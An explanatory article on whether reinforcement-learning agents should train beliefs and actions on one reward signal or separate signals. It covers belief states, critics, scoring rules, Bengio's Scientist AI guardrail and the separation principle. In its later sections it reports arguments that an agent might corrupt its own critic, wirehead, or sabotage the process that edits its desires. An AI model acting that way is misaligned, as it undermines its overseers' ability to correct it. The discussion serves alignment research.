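# Separate or shared learning signals for belief and behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents

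## What it means to learn beliefs and behaviour from different signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The term comes from research on animals, where a response becomes more frequent if it leads to something satisfying. An agent that cannot see everything relevant to its decisions must learn both what is true and what to do. Its designer can use the reward to teach both, or can train beliefs with a separate learner scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. The choice matters because a false belief can be more rewarding than a true one, so a signal that strengthens whatever came before a good outcome may strengthen false beliefs along with useful actions.

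### The lion, the tax letter and the fog of war

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander posed the problem in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), crediting the idea to a dialogue between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who both write about AI risk. Suppose someone travels to a country full of lions and a lion mauls them. The part of the brain that suggested the trip should lose influence over later plans, and on the simplest account of reinforcement it does, because an outcome worse than expected weakens whatever produced it. Now suppose the same person merely sees a lion. Their visual cortex identifies it correctly, but the resulting terror and ruined day are also worse than expected. If the same rule trained the visual cortex, the person would gradually stop recognising lions, and eventually a lion would eat them. Since people do keep recognising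 lions, Alexander concluded that the brain uses this kind of learning in behavioural regions, which it improves, but not in epistemic regions, which it would make worse.

Alexander called the distinction fuzzy. If a yellowish blob at the edge of vision might be a lion, turning one's head to check is an action, so reward should be able to discourage it, but its purpose is to learn something. He thought most people would turn. But people who suspect they are behind on their taxes dread opening the budgeting program to check, and a commenter named Fox gave the similar example of leaving a letter from the tax office unopened.

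These examples show two different failures. In wishful thinking, training beliefs on reward shifts them towards what is pleasant, so the taxpayer becomes convinced that the return went in on time. Information avoidance means avoiding evidence without changing the belief, as when the taxpayer suspects the worst and leaves the envelope unopened. Alexander suggested, in what he labelled speculation, that thinking about taxes runs partly on circuits that reward can train, enough to teach people not to check but not enough to persuade them that they have paid.

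Several readers objected that an agent that counts all its future reward would still learn to see lions, because being eaten is much worse than being frightened. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alexander answered with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green up arrow feels good and a red down arrow feels bad. Because the investor never sells, misreading the arrow would bring no later penalty, yet the investor does not begin to hallucinate green arrows. Alexander granted that this does not prove that reward cannot affect perception. Reward might shape only the broad principles of vision, so that any change big enough to flip the arrow would damage eyesight in general.

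In the same post, a reader extends the puzzle from brains to machines by asking how AlphaStar learned to overcome the fear of checking what the fog of war covers. AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a "fog" hides the parts of the map that the player's units cannot currently see. A scout sent into the fog may bring back the bad news that an army is approaching. The post also includes the remark that the elegant solution would be separate reinforcement and epistemic learners, while the ugly one would be to make a possible lion scarier than an actual lion, so that checking brings relief. Both the question and the remark rest on the assumption that a program trained on reward would avoid looking, but whether it would depends on how the training works.

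### What the agent cannot see

At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations to actions. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. In an example from Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. In the case of the lion, only the immediate fright would count if γ were near zero, while the mauling counts almost in full if γ is near one.

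Under partial observability, an agent's observations do not reveal the full state of its environment. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in a large office building, where its moves sometimes overshoot and one kind of junction sometimes looks like another. If the robot responded only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing at every spot that looked the same, so it needs a memory. Remembering only its most likely location is not enough, because the best action also depends on how certain the robot is. If it is nearly sure it is on the fourth floor, it should continue its errand, but if the seventh floor seems almost as likely, it might do better to go and read a sign.

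What the robot should keep is its belief state, written b: the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed and done so far. Updating it takes two pieces of knowledge about the world. T(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and Z(o|s',a) is the probability of observing o on arriving there. After an action and an observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

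b'(s') ∝ Z(o|s',a) Σ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states s the agent might have been in and updates the old belief to account for the action. The factor Z then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others. The sign ∝ means that the last step is to rescale the numbers so that they add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts on one of those three without knowing which, so each gets a probability of 0.333. It then tries to move east. Moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go the opposite way, and a move off the end of the row leaves the agent where it is. Updating the probabilities for this move gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. But the agent does not see the goal, so the third square's probability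 becomes 0, and rescaling the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the fourth square has a probability of 0.736, so the agent has learned a good deal about where it is despite seeing only identical squares.

A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means that an agent can get as much reward by acting on the belief state alone as by acting on its whole history of actions and observations.

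The reward appears nowhere in the update. How unpleasant a lion is does not affect how probable a lion is, and reward matters only afterwards, when the policy chooses an action based on the belief. An agent that could apply the formula exactly would therefore not favour pleasant beliefs over unpleasant ones. Real agents cannot apply it exactly, because exact beliefs are infeasible to compute in all but the simplest problems. Engineers in aerospace and robotics routinely compute approximate beliefs. Mainstream reinforcement-learning research mostly relies on implicit summaries of the past instead, as Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*. Their example is AlphaStar, which keeps its summary in a recurrent network, a network that passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Nothing in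 the network's design makes that vector a probability distribution. The network learns in training what to store about the hidden part of the map, so the content depends on the training signal.

### How reward trains behaviour

The policy gradient is the standard way to train a policy directly. The agent plays an episode, choosing its actions with some randomness. For each action, the algorithm adds up the discounted reward that followed, called the return. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions with a high return more probable and actions with a low return less probable. The trained policy is the result of many thousands of these small adjustments. Noise is a major weakness of the method, because a good move in a game lost for other reasons becomes less probable along with the bad moves.

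A critic reduces the noise. It is a learned estimate, V, of the total future reward to expect from a situation, and it lets the algorithm ask whether things went better or worse than expected, where the raw return would only show whether they went well. The usual measure is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV' − V

Here r is the reward just received, V is the critic's estimate before the step, and V' is its estimate after the step. Suppose the critic's estimate for a walker is 10 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. The walker then turns and sees a lion. No reward or penalty has arrived yet, but the estimate drops to 2, so δ = 0 + 2 − 10 = −8.

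Methods that combine a policy with a critic can use this one number in two ways. The first is to correct the critic by moving its estimate for the earlier situation some fraction of the way towards r + γV'. Here that means lowering the estimate, which would remain wrong by 8 if it stayed at 10. The second is to change the policy by making the action just taken less probable. That action was turning the head, so this use is an algebraic form of Alexander's puzzle. A single update determines little of what the policy learns, though, because the gradient averages over many episodes, including those in which the walker did not look and the lion struck.

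An ordinary reward-trained agent already has one component, the critic, that improves by predicting accurately, even when the outcome is bad. But the critic predicts only how much reward to expect, so its estimate could be 2 whether the agent faces a lion or a cliff.

### How prediction trains beliefs

A reward evaluates only the action taken. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The phone shows how good the signal is at the current spot but not where to go for a better one, so the caller has to try other spots to find out whether they are better. Supervised learning, which trains a predictor on examples, uses richer information. Each example includes the right answer, and a loss function measures how far the prediction was from it, usually as the squared difference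 when the prediction is a number. The loss alone gives only the size of the error, but a learner that can compare its prediction with the right answer can also tell whether it was too high or too low.

Any prediction problem can be turned into a reward problem by giving more reward for smaller losses, but Barto and Dietterich see no clear reason to do so, because the result is a harder problem. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent and it rains. A forecaster who is told that it rained knows to go higher next time, but one who is told only "your reward is 0.36" has to try other forecasts to find out which way to go. The conversion does not work in reverse, because a reward learner only needs to find the best action. Its beliefs about the rewards can be wrong for nearly every action, as long as they rank the best one highest.

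Beliefs under partial observability are probabilities, so the loss must be a proper scoring rule, meaning a score on which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose that 30 per cent of yellowish blobs are lions. The average score for a forecast p is then 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)². The best forecast is the true probability, 0.3, which scores 0.21 on average. A wishful forecast of 0.1 and a fearful forecast of 0.5 both score 0.25.

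Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. If the score is the plain distance between p and y instead of its square, the average becomes 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0, so the best forecast gives the blob no chance of being a lion. Under a proper rule, a predictor that keeps improving moves towards calibration, where its stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

The Brier score, like Bayes' update, does not depend on how much a lion hurts, so training on it does not favour pleasant forecasts. But computing the score requires an observed outcome, y. If nobody ever looks at the blob, y is never observed and the forecast goes uncorrected, however wrong it is. A proper scoring rule therefore guards against wishful thinking but does not, by itself, address information avoidance.

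### Four designs

Designs differ in which signals can change the weights that hold the agent's beliefs. Four arrangements, lettered (a) to (d), cover the main possibilities.

Design (a) trains one network on reward only. The policy gradient shapes everything between observations and actions, including the memory. Adding a critic does not change the classification, since a critic predicts only reward. Any belief such a network holds is there because it helped raise the return or accompanied something that did. Gupta and colleagues call the supervision that policy gradients give to a representation sparse and indirect. Murphy says that recurrent policies often cope well with hidden information but typically will not plan to gather it, because they have no explicit notion of uncertainty. He adds that this behaviour can still emerge when an agent trains across many varied tasks, a method called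 meta-learning. Whether (a) produces agents that seek information is therefore an empirical question, and AlphaStar's use of scouts is one case to check.

(b) A shared network can be trained on reward plus an auxiliary prediction loss. The total loss is the reward-learning loss plus λ times the prediction loss, where the designer chooses the weight λ. Both gradients reach the same layers. The prediction term pushes those layers towards registering the lion. The reward term may push them the same way or a different way, and λ determines which term prevails when they conflict. Designers usually add the prediction loss to speed up learning, and accurate prediction is a means to that end. One example is BBF, which in 2024 held the best result on a benchmark of Atari games that allows the agent very little practice. Murphy lists a self-prediction loss among BBF's components, included to help the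 agent learn more from each sample.

(c) A belief module is trained on prediction and feeds a policy trained on reward, but reward cannot alter the module. In practice, the programmer freezes the module's weights or blocks the reward gradient before it reaches them. Kaelbling and colleagues earlier split their agent in a similar way, into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which acts on it. Their estimator, however, computes the belief from a known model of the world, so it needs no training.

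Gupta and colleagues study encoders, networks that compress an already computed belief into a form the policy can use. In one setup, they pretrain the encoder, freeze it, and then train only the policy and the critic on reward, which satisfies (c). In another, they keep training the pretrained encoder on reward, which violates (c) even though the learning rate is only a tenth of the normal one.

Even under a strict version of (c), reward can affect beliefs in one indirect way. The policy chooses where the agent goes and what it looks at, and therefore which examples the belief module learns from, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the examples come from a fixed source. If the policy had learned never to turn towards yellowish blobs, the belief module would learn little about them, even though reward never changed the module directly.

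(d) A predictor can also operate without a reward learner. Barto and Dietterich mention a system that takes an applicant's age, income and credit history and estimates the profit or loss from issuing a credit card. The system receives no reward, so reward cannot distort its beliefs. It also cannot gather more information about the applicant. Someone else has to decide which data to collect and whether to issue the card.

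## The case for two separate learners

Designs (c) and (d) keep reward from changing the weights that hold an agent's beliefs. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, made a general case for this in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). He argued that learning to act depends on learning to predict, and that the predictor needs protection from whatever is learning to act. He called this part of his post intuitive and conjectural.

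### Where the direction of improvement comes from

Credit assignment means using feedback about a whole system to decide how to change its parts. When a company's profit falls, its managers must work out whether the cause was poor products, expensive production or a recession, and in a recession the right response may be to change nothing. Training a network that has lost a game involves the same problem of deciding which of its millions of weights to change, if any.

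Demski starts from the claim that a learner needs a gradient, meaning a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. Predictors get gradients from the outcome itself, which shows which way the forecast should have moved, as in the rain forecaster example. A Bayesian learner makes the same kind of correction when it gives more weight to the hypotheses that made the outcome likely.

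An agent that is learning to act may take the decisive action at step 12 and collect the reward at step 32, with nothing to show that one led to the other. Even if it could match every reward to the right action, it would not know whether the reward was a good one, because it never sees what the other actions would have earned.

Demski concludes that the agent must get its gradient from something that already has one. A policy with a critic does this, since the critic learns from its own prediction errors and its estimates guide the policy. Practitioners call such methods model-free because they contain no predictor of observations, but Demski points out that the critic is still a learned predictor.

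The critic helps only if the policy's training signal cannot alter it. When the walker in the earlier example saw a lion, the critic's estimate fell from 10 to 2, an error of −8. Suppose the policy's training also adjusted the critic to make these errors as positive as possible. It could raise the second estimate from 2 to 12, which would turn the error into +2 and reinforce whatever the walker had just done, even though the lion was still there. Demski therefore describes an "incorruptible" epistemic system, which learns from its own prediction errors and supplies gradients to an instrumental system that learns to act.

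His example of corruption is the learning classifier system, a type of program that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. It consisted of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output earned money and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it. Parasitic rules could therefore grow rich by collecting payments for activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

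Demski's argument alone is not enough to support design (c), because the predictor it requires can be a critic, and an agent of design (a) can have a critic. The argument extends from protecting the critic to protecting beliefs about lions only if good credit assignment needs a model of what caused the reward. The managers who ignore a recession rely on such a model. If an agent assigns credit in the same way, any error that reward introduces into its model of the world will distort everything it learns with that model.

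### Learning to act without a predictor

Policy gradients are an obvious counterexample, since the simplest version has no critic. The method credits many actions with rewards they did not cause, but Demski grants that these mistakes should cancel out in the long run. It also does not need to estimate whether a reward was better than usual. Demski compares the method to a company that earned 100,000 in a quarter and cannot tell whether its chief executive deserves a bonus. If the company always pays the executive a fixed fraction of its earnings, some bonuses will be undeserved, but the incentive will be right on average.

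For example, suppose a walker who notices a yellowish blob looks at it half the time and walks on half the time. Looking earns 5 and walking on earns 3. A single parameter θ sets the probability of looking, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). After each episode, the policy gradient changes θ in proportion to the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. The slope is 1 − p = 0.5 for looking and −p = −0.5 for walking on, so looking raises θ by 2.5 and walking on lowers it by 1.5. The average change is +0.5, so the walker gradually learns to look, even though no episode includes both actions. But half of the changes lower θ, and every change, up or down, is at least three times the size of the average.

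A critic that has learned to expect a reward of 4 removes the noise in this example. Training then uses the reward minus 4, so looking counts as +1 and walking on counts as −1. Both kinds of episode now push θ up by 0.5, which is the same average push as before. In a realistic task, where rewards also vary for other reasons, a critic removes only part of the noise.

Demski points out another drawback of policy gradients: the mistakes cancel only if the agent faces the same situations repeatedly. That can happen to a program in a simulator, but not to a tourist who meets two lions in a lifetime. Demski also considers a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that does not need repeated situations. The agent decides when to evaluate its recent changes, and it undoes them if its average reward has fallen below its lifetime average. But if the environment subtracts a little more from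 every reward as time passes, each period looks worse than the one before, and the agent keeps undoing whatever it learns.

Evolution also learns without a predictor, as Demski acknowledges, because a genome's reproductive success is the gradient. An animal cannot learn from that gradient during its lifetime, because its reproductive success is not settled until it dies.

An agent can therefore learn to act without a separate predictor. But a predictor makes that learning more efficient, especially when experience is scarce or seldom repeats itself.

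### Ned and the spider

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, argues more directly against training everything on one signal. He imagines a designer who rebuilds the brain of a man called Ned around a single rule. Whenever something very bad happens, the rule edits synapses throughout the brain to make it less likely in similar situations. Ned goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

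The rule makes camping in the outback less appealing to Ned, as the designer wanted. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes come from backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. It calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the result, in the same way whether the weight holds plans or beliefs.

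Whether the damage to Ned's vision would last depends on where the bad signal comes from. If it comes from being bitten, later bites should reverse the change, as in the readers' objection about lions. But if it comes from fright, and the fright occurs only when his visual system detects a spider, then failing to recognise spiders prevents the fright, and more training would entrench the error. The danger is therefore greatest when the part being trained helps to compute its own reward.

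Design (c) would protect Ned's vision, because his visual system would learn from prediction errors alone. It would not keep his eyes open, because opening them is an action, which reward would still train. Byrnes makes the same case for multiple training signals using the examples of songbirds and a future AI whose choice of words he would train separately from its planning.

### Reuse, inspection and blame

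A more ordinary engineering reason to keep beliefs separate is that a belief stays useful when the goal changes. Suppose a belief module gives a 0.3 probability that the blob is a lion. A hiker would lose 20 points by walking into a lion and 3 points by taking a detour. The hiker would lose 6 points on average by walking on, so the detour is better. A photographer in a safe vehicle, who would gain 20 points from meeting a lion, should drive on. Both can use the same probability, although their rewards differ. A network trained entirely on the hiker's rewards might have learned only to turn away from yellowish blobs, and the photographer would have to retrain it.

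Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a more elaborate version of this idea. Separate functions learn to estimate different properties of a plan, such as how likely it is to lead to a lot of food. A simple formula then combines the estimates into a score, adding points for food when the agent is hungry and subtracting them when it is full. An agent could learn from reward alone to eat only when hungry, but it would need more trial and error. Byrnes also hopes that supervisors could use such a formula to change an AI's goals instantly, though he has no specific plan for which properties the functions should estimate.

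Gupta and colleagues point to similar advantages in robotics. Because a belief conveys an estimate and its uncertainty in a standard form, engineers can replace a camera or the algorithm that computes the belief without changing the policy. They can also penalise the policy for entering situations where the belief assigns a high probability to danger.

After an accident, investigators can check whether the belief was wrong or the policy made a poor decision despite a sound belief. Suppose a lion mauls a hiker who was following such a system. If the belief module had given a 60 per cent probability of a lion, the fault lies with the policy or the rewards that trained it. If it had given 2 per cent, the module may be at fault, but one accident can't establish that, because events with a 2 per cent probability do sometimes happen. The investigators would have to collect many 2 per cent forecasts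 and check whether lions appeared in about 2 per cent of those cases.

Inspection also requires an output that people can read. A module shielded from reward can still send the policy a vector of numbers that nobody understands. Reward would not bias that output, but an investigator would learn little from it.

### When separation costs nothing

In one well-known class of problems, control theorists have proved that designing the estimator and the controller separately loses nothing. The class is linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. In one dimension, the state x and the observation y follow these equations:

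x' = ax + bu + w

y = cx + v

Here u is the action, x' is the next state, and w and v are random noise. The problem is linear because the equations contain only multiples of x and u. It is quadratic because the aim is to minimise the expected sum over time of qx² + ru², where q sets the penalty for being away from zero and r sets the penalty for acting. It is Gaussian because the noise and the starting state follow bell curves. The theorem also assumes that the noise is independent from step to step, that the designer knows a, b, c and the size of the noise, and that the controller stores its past observations and actions.

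Under these assumptions, the best estimator is the Kalman filter. It predicts the next state from the last estimate and the action, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the actual and expected observations. The best action is u = −kx̂, where x̂ is the filter's estimate and k is a fixed multiplier or, if the task has a deadline, one that changes on a schedule set in advance. Both the filter and the multiplier depend on the equations, but only the filter depends on the noise and only the multiplier depends on q and r. The two can therefore be designed separately, and no joint design would do better. This result is called the separation principle.

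For example, a robot on a line might have one step to move closer to 0. Its belief about its position has mean m and variance P, where P measures uncertainty. Its penalty is u² for a move of u, plus the square of its new position. The expected penalty is (m + u)² + P + u², which is lowest at u = −m/2, whatever P is. If m is 4, the robot should move by −2, and the expected penalty is 8 + P. Greater uncertainty raises the expected penalty but doesn't change the best move.

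The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem is unusual because no action changes how much the robot will learn from its sensors, so the separation principle has no bearing on information avoidance. Kaelbling and colleagues' office robot, by contrast, may do better to read a sign when it is unsure which floor it is on. The separation principle does not hold in general when the agent has to discover a and b by experiment, because its actions then affect what it learns.

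A weaker kind of separation holds under partial observability in general. Bayes' rule doesn't use the reward, so a designer can build an exact belief estimator without knowing the agent's goal. The policy must then use the whole belief, including its uncertainty, and account for the benefits of gathering information. If the estimator is approximate, something must also determine which errors are tolerable. Demski himself worries that a fully protected learner could not focus on predicting what matters.

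### Scientist AI, a predictor with no reward learner

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is a prominent advocate of design (d). He and his co-workers propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It consists of a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of any proposed answer to a question. The system has no goals and keeps no memory between questions. Its designers want it to speed up scientific research and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if that probability was too high.

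Such a system has to learn largely from what people have written, and much of that is false. A network that learns to continue human text learns what people would say, which can differ from what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting most of the training data as records of claims. The sentence "AI will never surpass humans" would become a record that a certain author wrote it on a certain date. The predictor can treat this record as a fact and separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

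They also address a problem that a proper scoring rule does not solve. Suppose a widely trusted predictor forecasts that a bank will fail. The customers withdraw their money, the bank fails, and the forecast gets an excellent score. If the developers kept training the predictor on such scores, they could end up rewarding forecasts that make themselves come true.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant". Each training run uses a fixed dataset, and developers may not select or adjust the predictor during that run based on what happens when people use its answers. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers may record those effects as ordinary observations in the dataset for a later run. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

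The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause a specified serious harm with more than a set probability even behind a guardrail. The chance is at most C × R. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

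Those numbers are only illustrative, and the safety case depends on the real values. Bengio and colleagues argue, without measuring either quantity, that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. The theorem also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

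Building such an agent would not be hard. Bengio's 2025 plan acknowledges that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and have another program carry out the answers. The result would resemble design (c), with the user's program acting as the policy. The planned defence is for the Scientist AI to check its own answers for danger and withhold the risky ones.

Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada has since set aside C$150 million for the project and Germany has announced €100 million, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The technical work is at an early stage. The 2026 paper lists requirements for turning raw text into records of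 claims but doesn't give a finished algorithm, and it supports its case with proofs and informal arguments. The 2025 plan was to first fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail and later train a Scientist AI from scratch.

### Would an agent keep the division?

Demski raised an objection to his own conclusion. An agent with a protected epistemic system tries to maximise utility when it looks at the world and accuracy when it looks at its beliefs. He wrote that this makes it "two different consequentialist agents", meaning two agents that each choose actions for their results. If the part that pursues utility could rewrite the whole system, it might remove the protection around the predictor, and would then lose the source of gradients that had allowed it to learn to act.

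Byrnes replied that an agent can be content with parts that do not share its goals. He would enjoy having access to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing program, and would not mind that it aims to win chess games rather than to promote human flourishing. He feels the same about a pocket calculator. If he could edit his own brain, he would not retrain his vision on the reward signal that trains his decisions, because he wants to see the world accurately. A divided agent can be reflectively stable, meaning that it would choose to keep its design after examining it.

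Suppose an agent with separate learners for belief and behaviour considers replacing its lion detector with one that always reports an empty field. It predicts the results using its current, accurate beliefs, so it foresees being eaten. Almost any goal that concerns the outside world therefore gives it a reason to refuse. The exception is an agent whose goal is to feel safe, or to receive a high reward signal by whatever means, which would find the replacement attractive. The stability of the division between the two learners thus depends on which goals the agent has learned from reward.

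The phrase "two agents" also overstates what an ordinary predictor does. The predictor corrects its errors after each outcome, but it does not plan ways to become more accurate, such as making the world more predictable. Byrnes's reply depends on this, because he would want AlphaZero to share his goals if it were an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeker.

A capable agent may have more reason to resist its reward learner than its epistemic learner. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a planning agent and a separate process that keeps editing the agent's desires to match the reward. He expects the agent to sabotage that process by default, because the edits threaten its current desires. The agent doesn't have this reason to resist more accurate beliefs, which help it get what it already wants.

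Byrnes allows that a divided agent may be unstable partway through training. Early on, the planning part cannot yet undermine the other parts. Late in training, if all goes well, it understands the design and endorses it. In between, there may be a period when it can interfere but does not yet endorse the design. Byrnes calls this period the Fraught Valley. He would try to shorten it by making the other parts hard to tamper with and by instilling good motives early, and he expects the work to be "a terrifying awful mess".

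## The case for a single reward signal

A separate epistemic learner complicates an agent, because the designer has to choose what the learner should predict, score its predictions and keep reward from changing its weights. Design (a) needs none of this. Its supporters argue that it also loses nothing, because an agent with false beliefs tends to act badly and earn less, so reward already trains beliefs through the actions that depend on them.

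### Perception as a means to reward

The best-known statement of this view is *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton at DeepMind. They proposed that perception, knowledge, language and the other abilities of intelligent beings all serve to maximise the reward an agent gets by acting in its environment. They thought that even a simple reward could be enough to produce these abilities if the environment was rich. For example, an agent rewarded only for finding food in a country full of lions would have to recognise lions, remember where they hunt and guess where they will go next, or it would soon stop collecting reward.

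The usual alternative to a single reward is to give each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects or predicting the next word. According to McGill University's lecture slides on *Reward is Enough*, this approach has brought great progress in specialised fields, but the pieces have been very difficult to put together. With a common goal, the designer knows what the pieces are for. An agent that learns from reward can also weigh the time it takes to turn its head against what it might see, whereas a system that only labels pictures has no basis for deciding whether to turn. The slides add that the world may be too complex to model in full without goals to focus the effort.

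Their main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Earlier programmers had treated local tactics, endgames and the shapes that stones form as separate problems. AlphaGo aimed only to win, and it became good at all three. This is better evidence about skill than about beliefs, because both players can see the whole board. The original AlphaGo also learned partly by predicting human experts' moves.

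### Given a lion, it pays to see one

Fox, the commenter with the unopened tax letter, applied the same view to Alexander's puzzle. *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* reprints the exchange, in which Fox objected that reinforcement learning compares an action with the other actions available in the same state, rather than simply strengthening whatever came before a pleasant surprise.

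In the earlier example, the critic's estimate fell from 10 to 2 when the walker turned and saw a lion that was already there. Suppose that a walker with a lion nearby can expect 2 points if it recognises the lion and backs away, and −30 if it walks on unaware. Recognising the lion is then worth 32 points when one is nearby. The estimate fell only because the 10 was an average over walks with and without lions. It would not have fallen if the critic's input had already included the lion's presence.

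The walker does not know the true state. Fox answered that an agent can use its belief state instead, provided it updates its beliefs approximately by Bayes' rule. Otherwise it can run into the trouble Alexander described. But Bayesian beliefs also earn the most reward, so reward should favour them, and in principle it could train even the visual cortex to recognise lions.

This argument contains a circular dependency, because the agent needs good beliefs to assign credit correctly but needs correct credit to learn those beliefs. Policy gradients avoid this problem because they do not need a belief state, but they are noisy and need a lot of repeated experience, as Demski described.

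Fox argued instead that people who leave the tax letter unopened may have a sound learning process but a bad reward signal. If the dread of opening the envelope subtracts 5 points and the information inside is worth 2 points on average, leaving it closed maximises reward. Fox added that people probably also underestimate how likely bad news is and how serious it would be, and attributed this to poor estimation. But wishful thinking would also produce a persistent underestimate of bad news.

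Fox also compared the brain to an organisation in which managers cannot always tell the person who reports a problem from the person who caused it. Until the managers have enough data to do so, it is optimal to penalise the messenger to the extent that the messenger might be to blame. So a reward learner's reluctance to look could be a temporary result of limited experience.

Alexander agreed that a perfect Bayesian would not have his problem, but he doubted that people come close to being one. While on a diet, he walked through the kitchen of friends who sometimes leave brownies on the counter. He did not want to see any, because he would eat them, but he also did not want to miss them. He ended up looking at the edge of the counter and avoiding the part where brownies were most likely to be.

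### An error that nothing punishes

Alexander's example of a Bitcoin investor who never sells is harder for Fox to explain than the lion. Fox recommends comparing a correct reading with a misreading while holding the facts fixed. If the price has fallen, misreading the red arrow as green is then more rewarding than reading it correctly, yet investors still read it correctly.

Alexander compared vision with dieting. The long-run benefits of being healthy should outweigh the pleasure of a brownie, but they correct people's eating very inconsistently. If the same distant consequences trained vision, it should be about as unreliable as dieting, yet people consistently see lions as lions.

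A defender of design (a) can cite Alexander's concession that reward might shape only the broad principles of vision, since the skills used to read the arrow are also used to read traffic lights and warning signs.

Like Ned's fright, the investor's reward is a feeling that his own brain produces from what he thinks he sees. A trading program's reward usually comes from its account balance, which it cannot raise by misreading an arrow. If the arrow affects none of its trades, misreading it does not change the reward. Reward would then not teach the program to read the arrow correctly, but it would not make the program optimistic either. The investor example is therefore stronger evidence about how brains learn than about how reward affects a program when it comes from outside.

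### Refusing dominated choices

Fox's claim that reward favours Bayesian beliefs resembles older formal results, including the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A decision rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. For problems with finitely many states, the theorem shows that every undominated rule is the best rule for some set of prior probabilities. An agent that avoids dominated rules therefore acts as if it had a prior and updated it by Bayes' rule.

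Take the hiker who loses 20 points by walking into a lion and 3 points by making a detour. Suppose that lions look like yellowish blobs 90 per cent of the time, and that empty grass does so 20 per cent of the time. The hiker can follow one of four simple rules:

| Rule | Average loss if there is a lion | Average loss if there is no lion | Prior chance of a lion at which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
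| Always walk on | 20 | 0 | Below 3.8% |
| Detour only on seeing a blob | 4.7 | 0.6 | 3.8% to 58.5% |
| Always detour | 3 | 3 | Above 58.5% |
| Detour only on seeing no blob | 18.3 | 2.4 | None |

Detouring only when there is no blob does worse than detouring only for blobs, whether or not there is a lion, so no prior could justify it. Each of the other rules is best for some range of priors.

The proof is geometric. Each rule, including any random mixture of rules, corresponds to a point whose two coordinates are its losses with and without a lion. The points form a convex shape, and the undominated ones lie on its lower-left edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the prior.

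The theorem does not require the prior to be accurate. A hiker who always walks on is undominated, even in a region where 30 per cent of such places contain a lion. Reward corrects some of the inaccuracy in the prior. In that region, always walking on loses 6 points on average, always detouring loses 3, and detouring for blobs loses 1.83, so training on reward would favour detouring for blobs. But hikers with priors of 5 and 50 per cent would both choose that rule and earn the same reward. Reward corrects a belief only until the remaining error stops affecting decisions, whereas the Brier score would still differ between the two hikers.

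### What a competent agent must contain

More varied decisions would expose more errors. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals contains an accurate world model, however its designers built or trained it.

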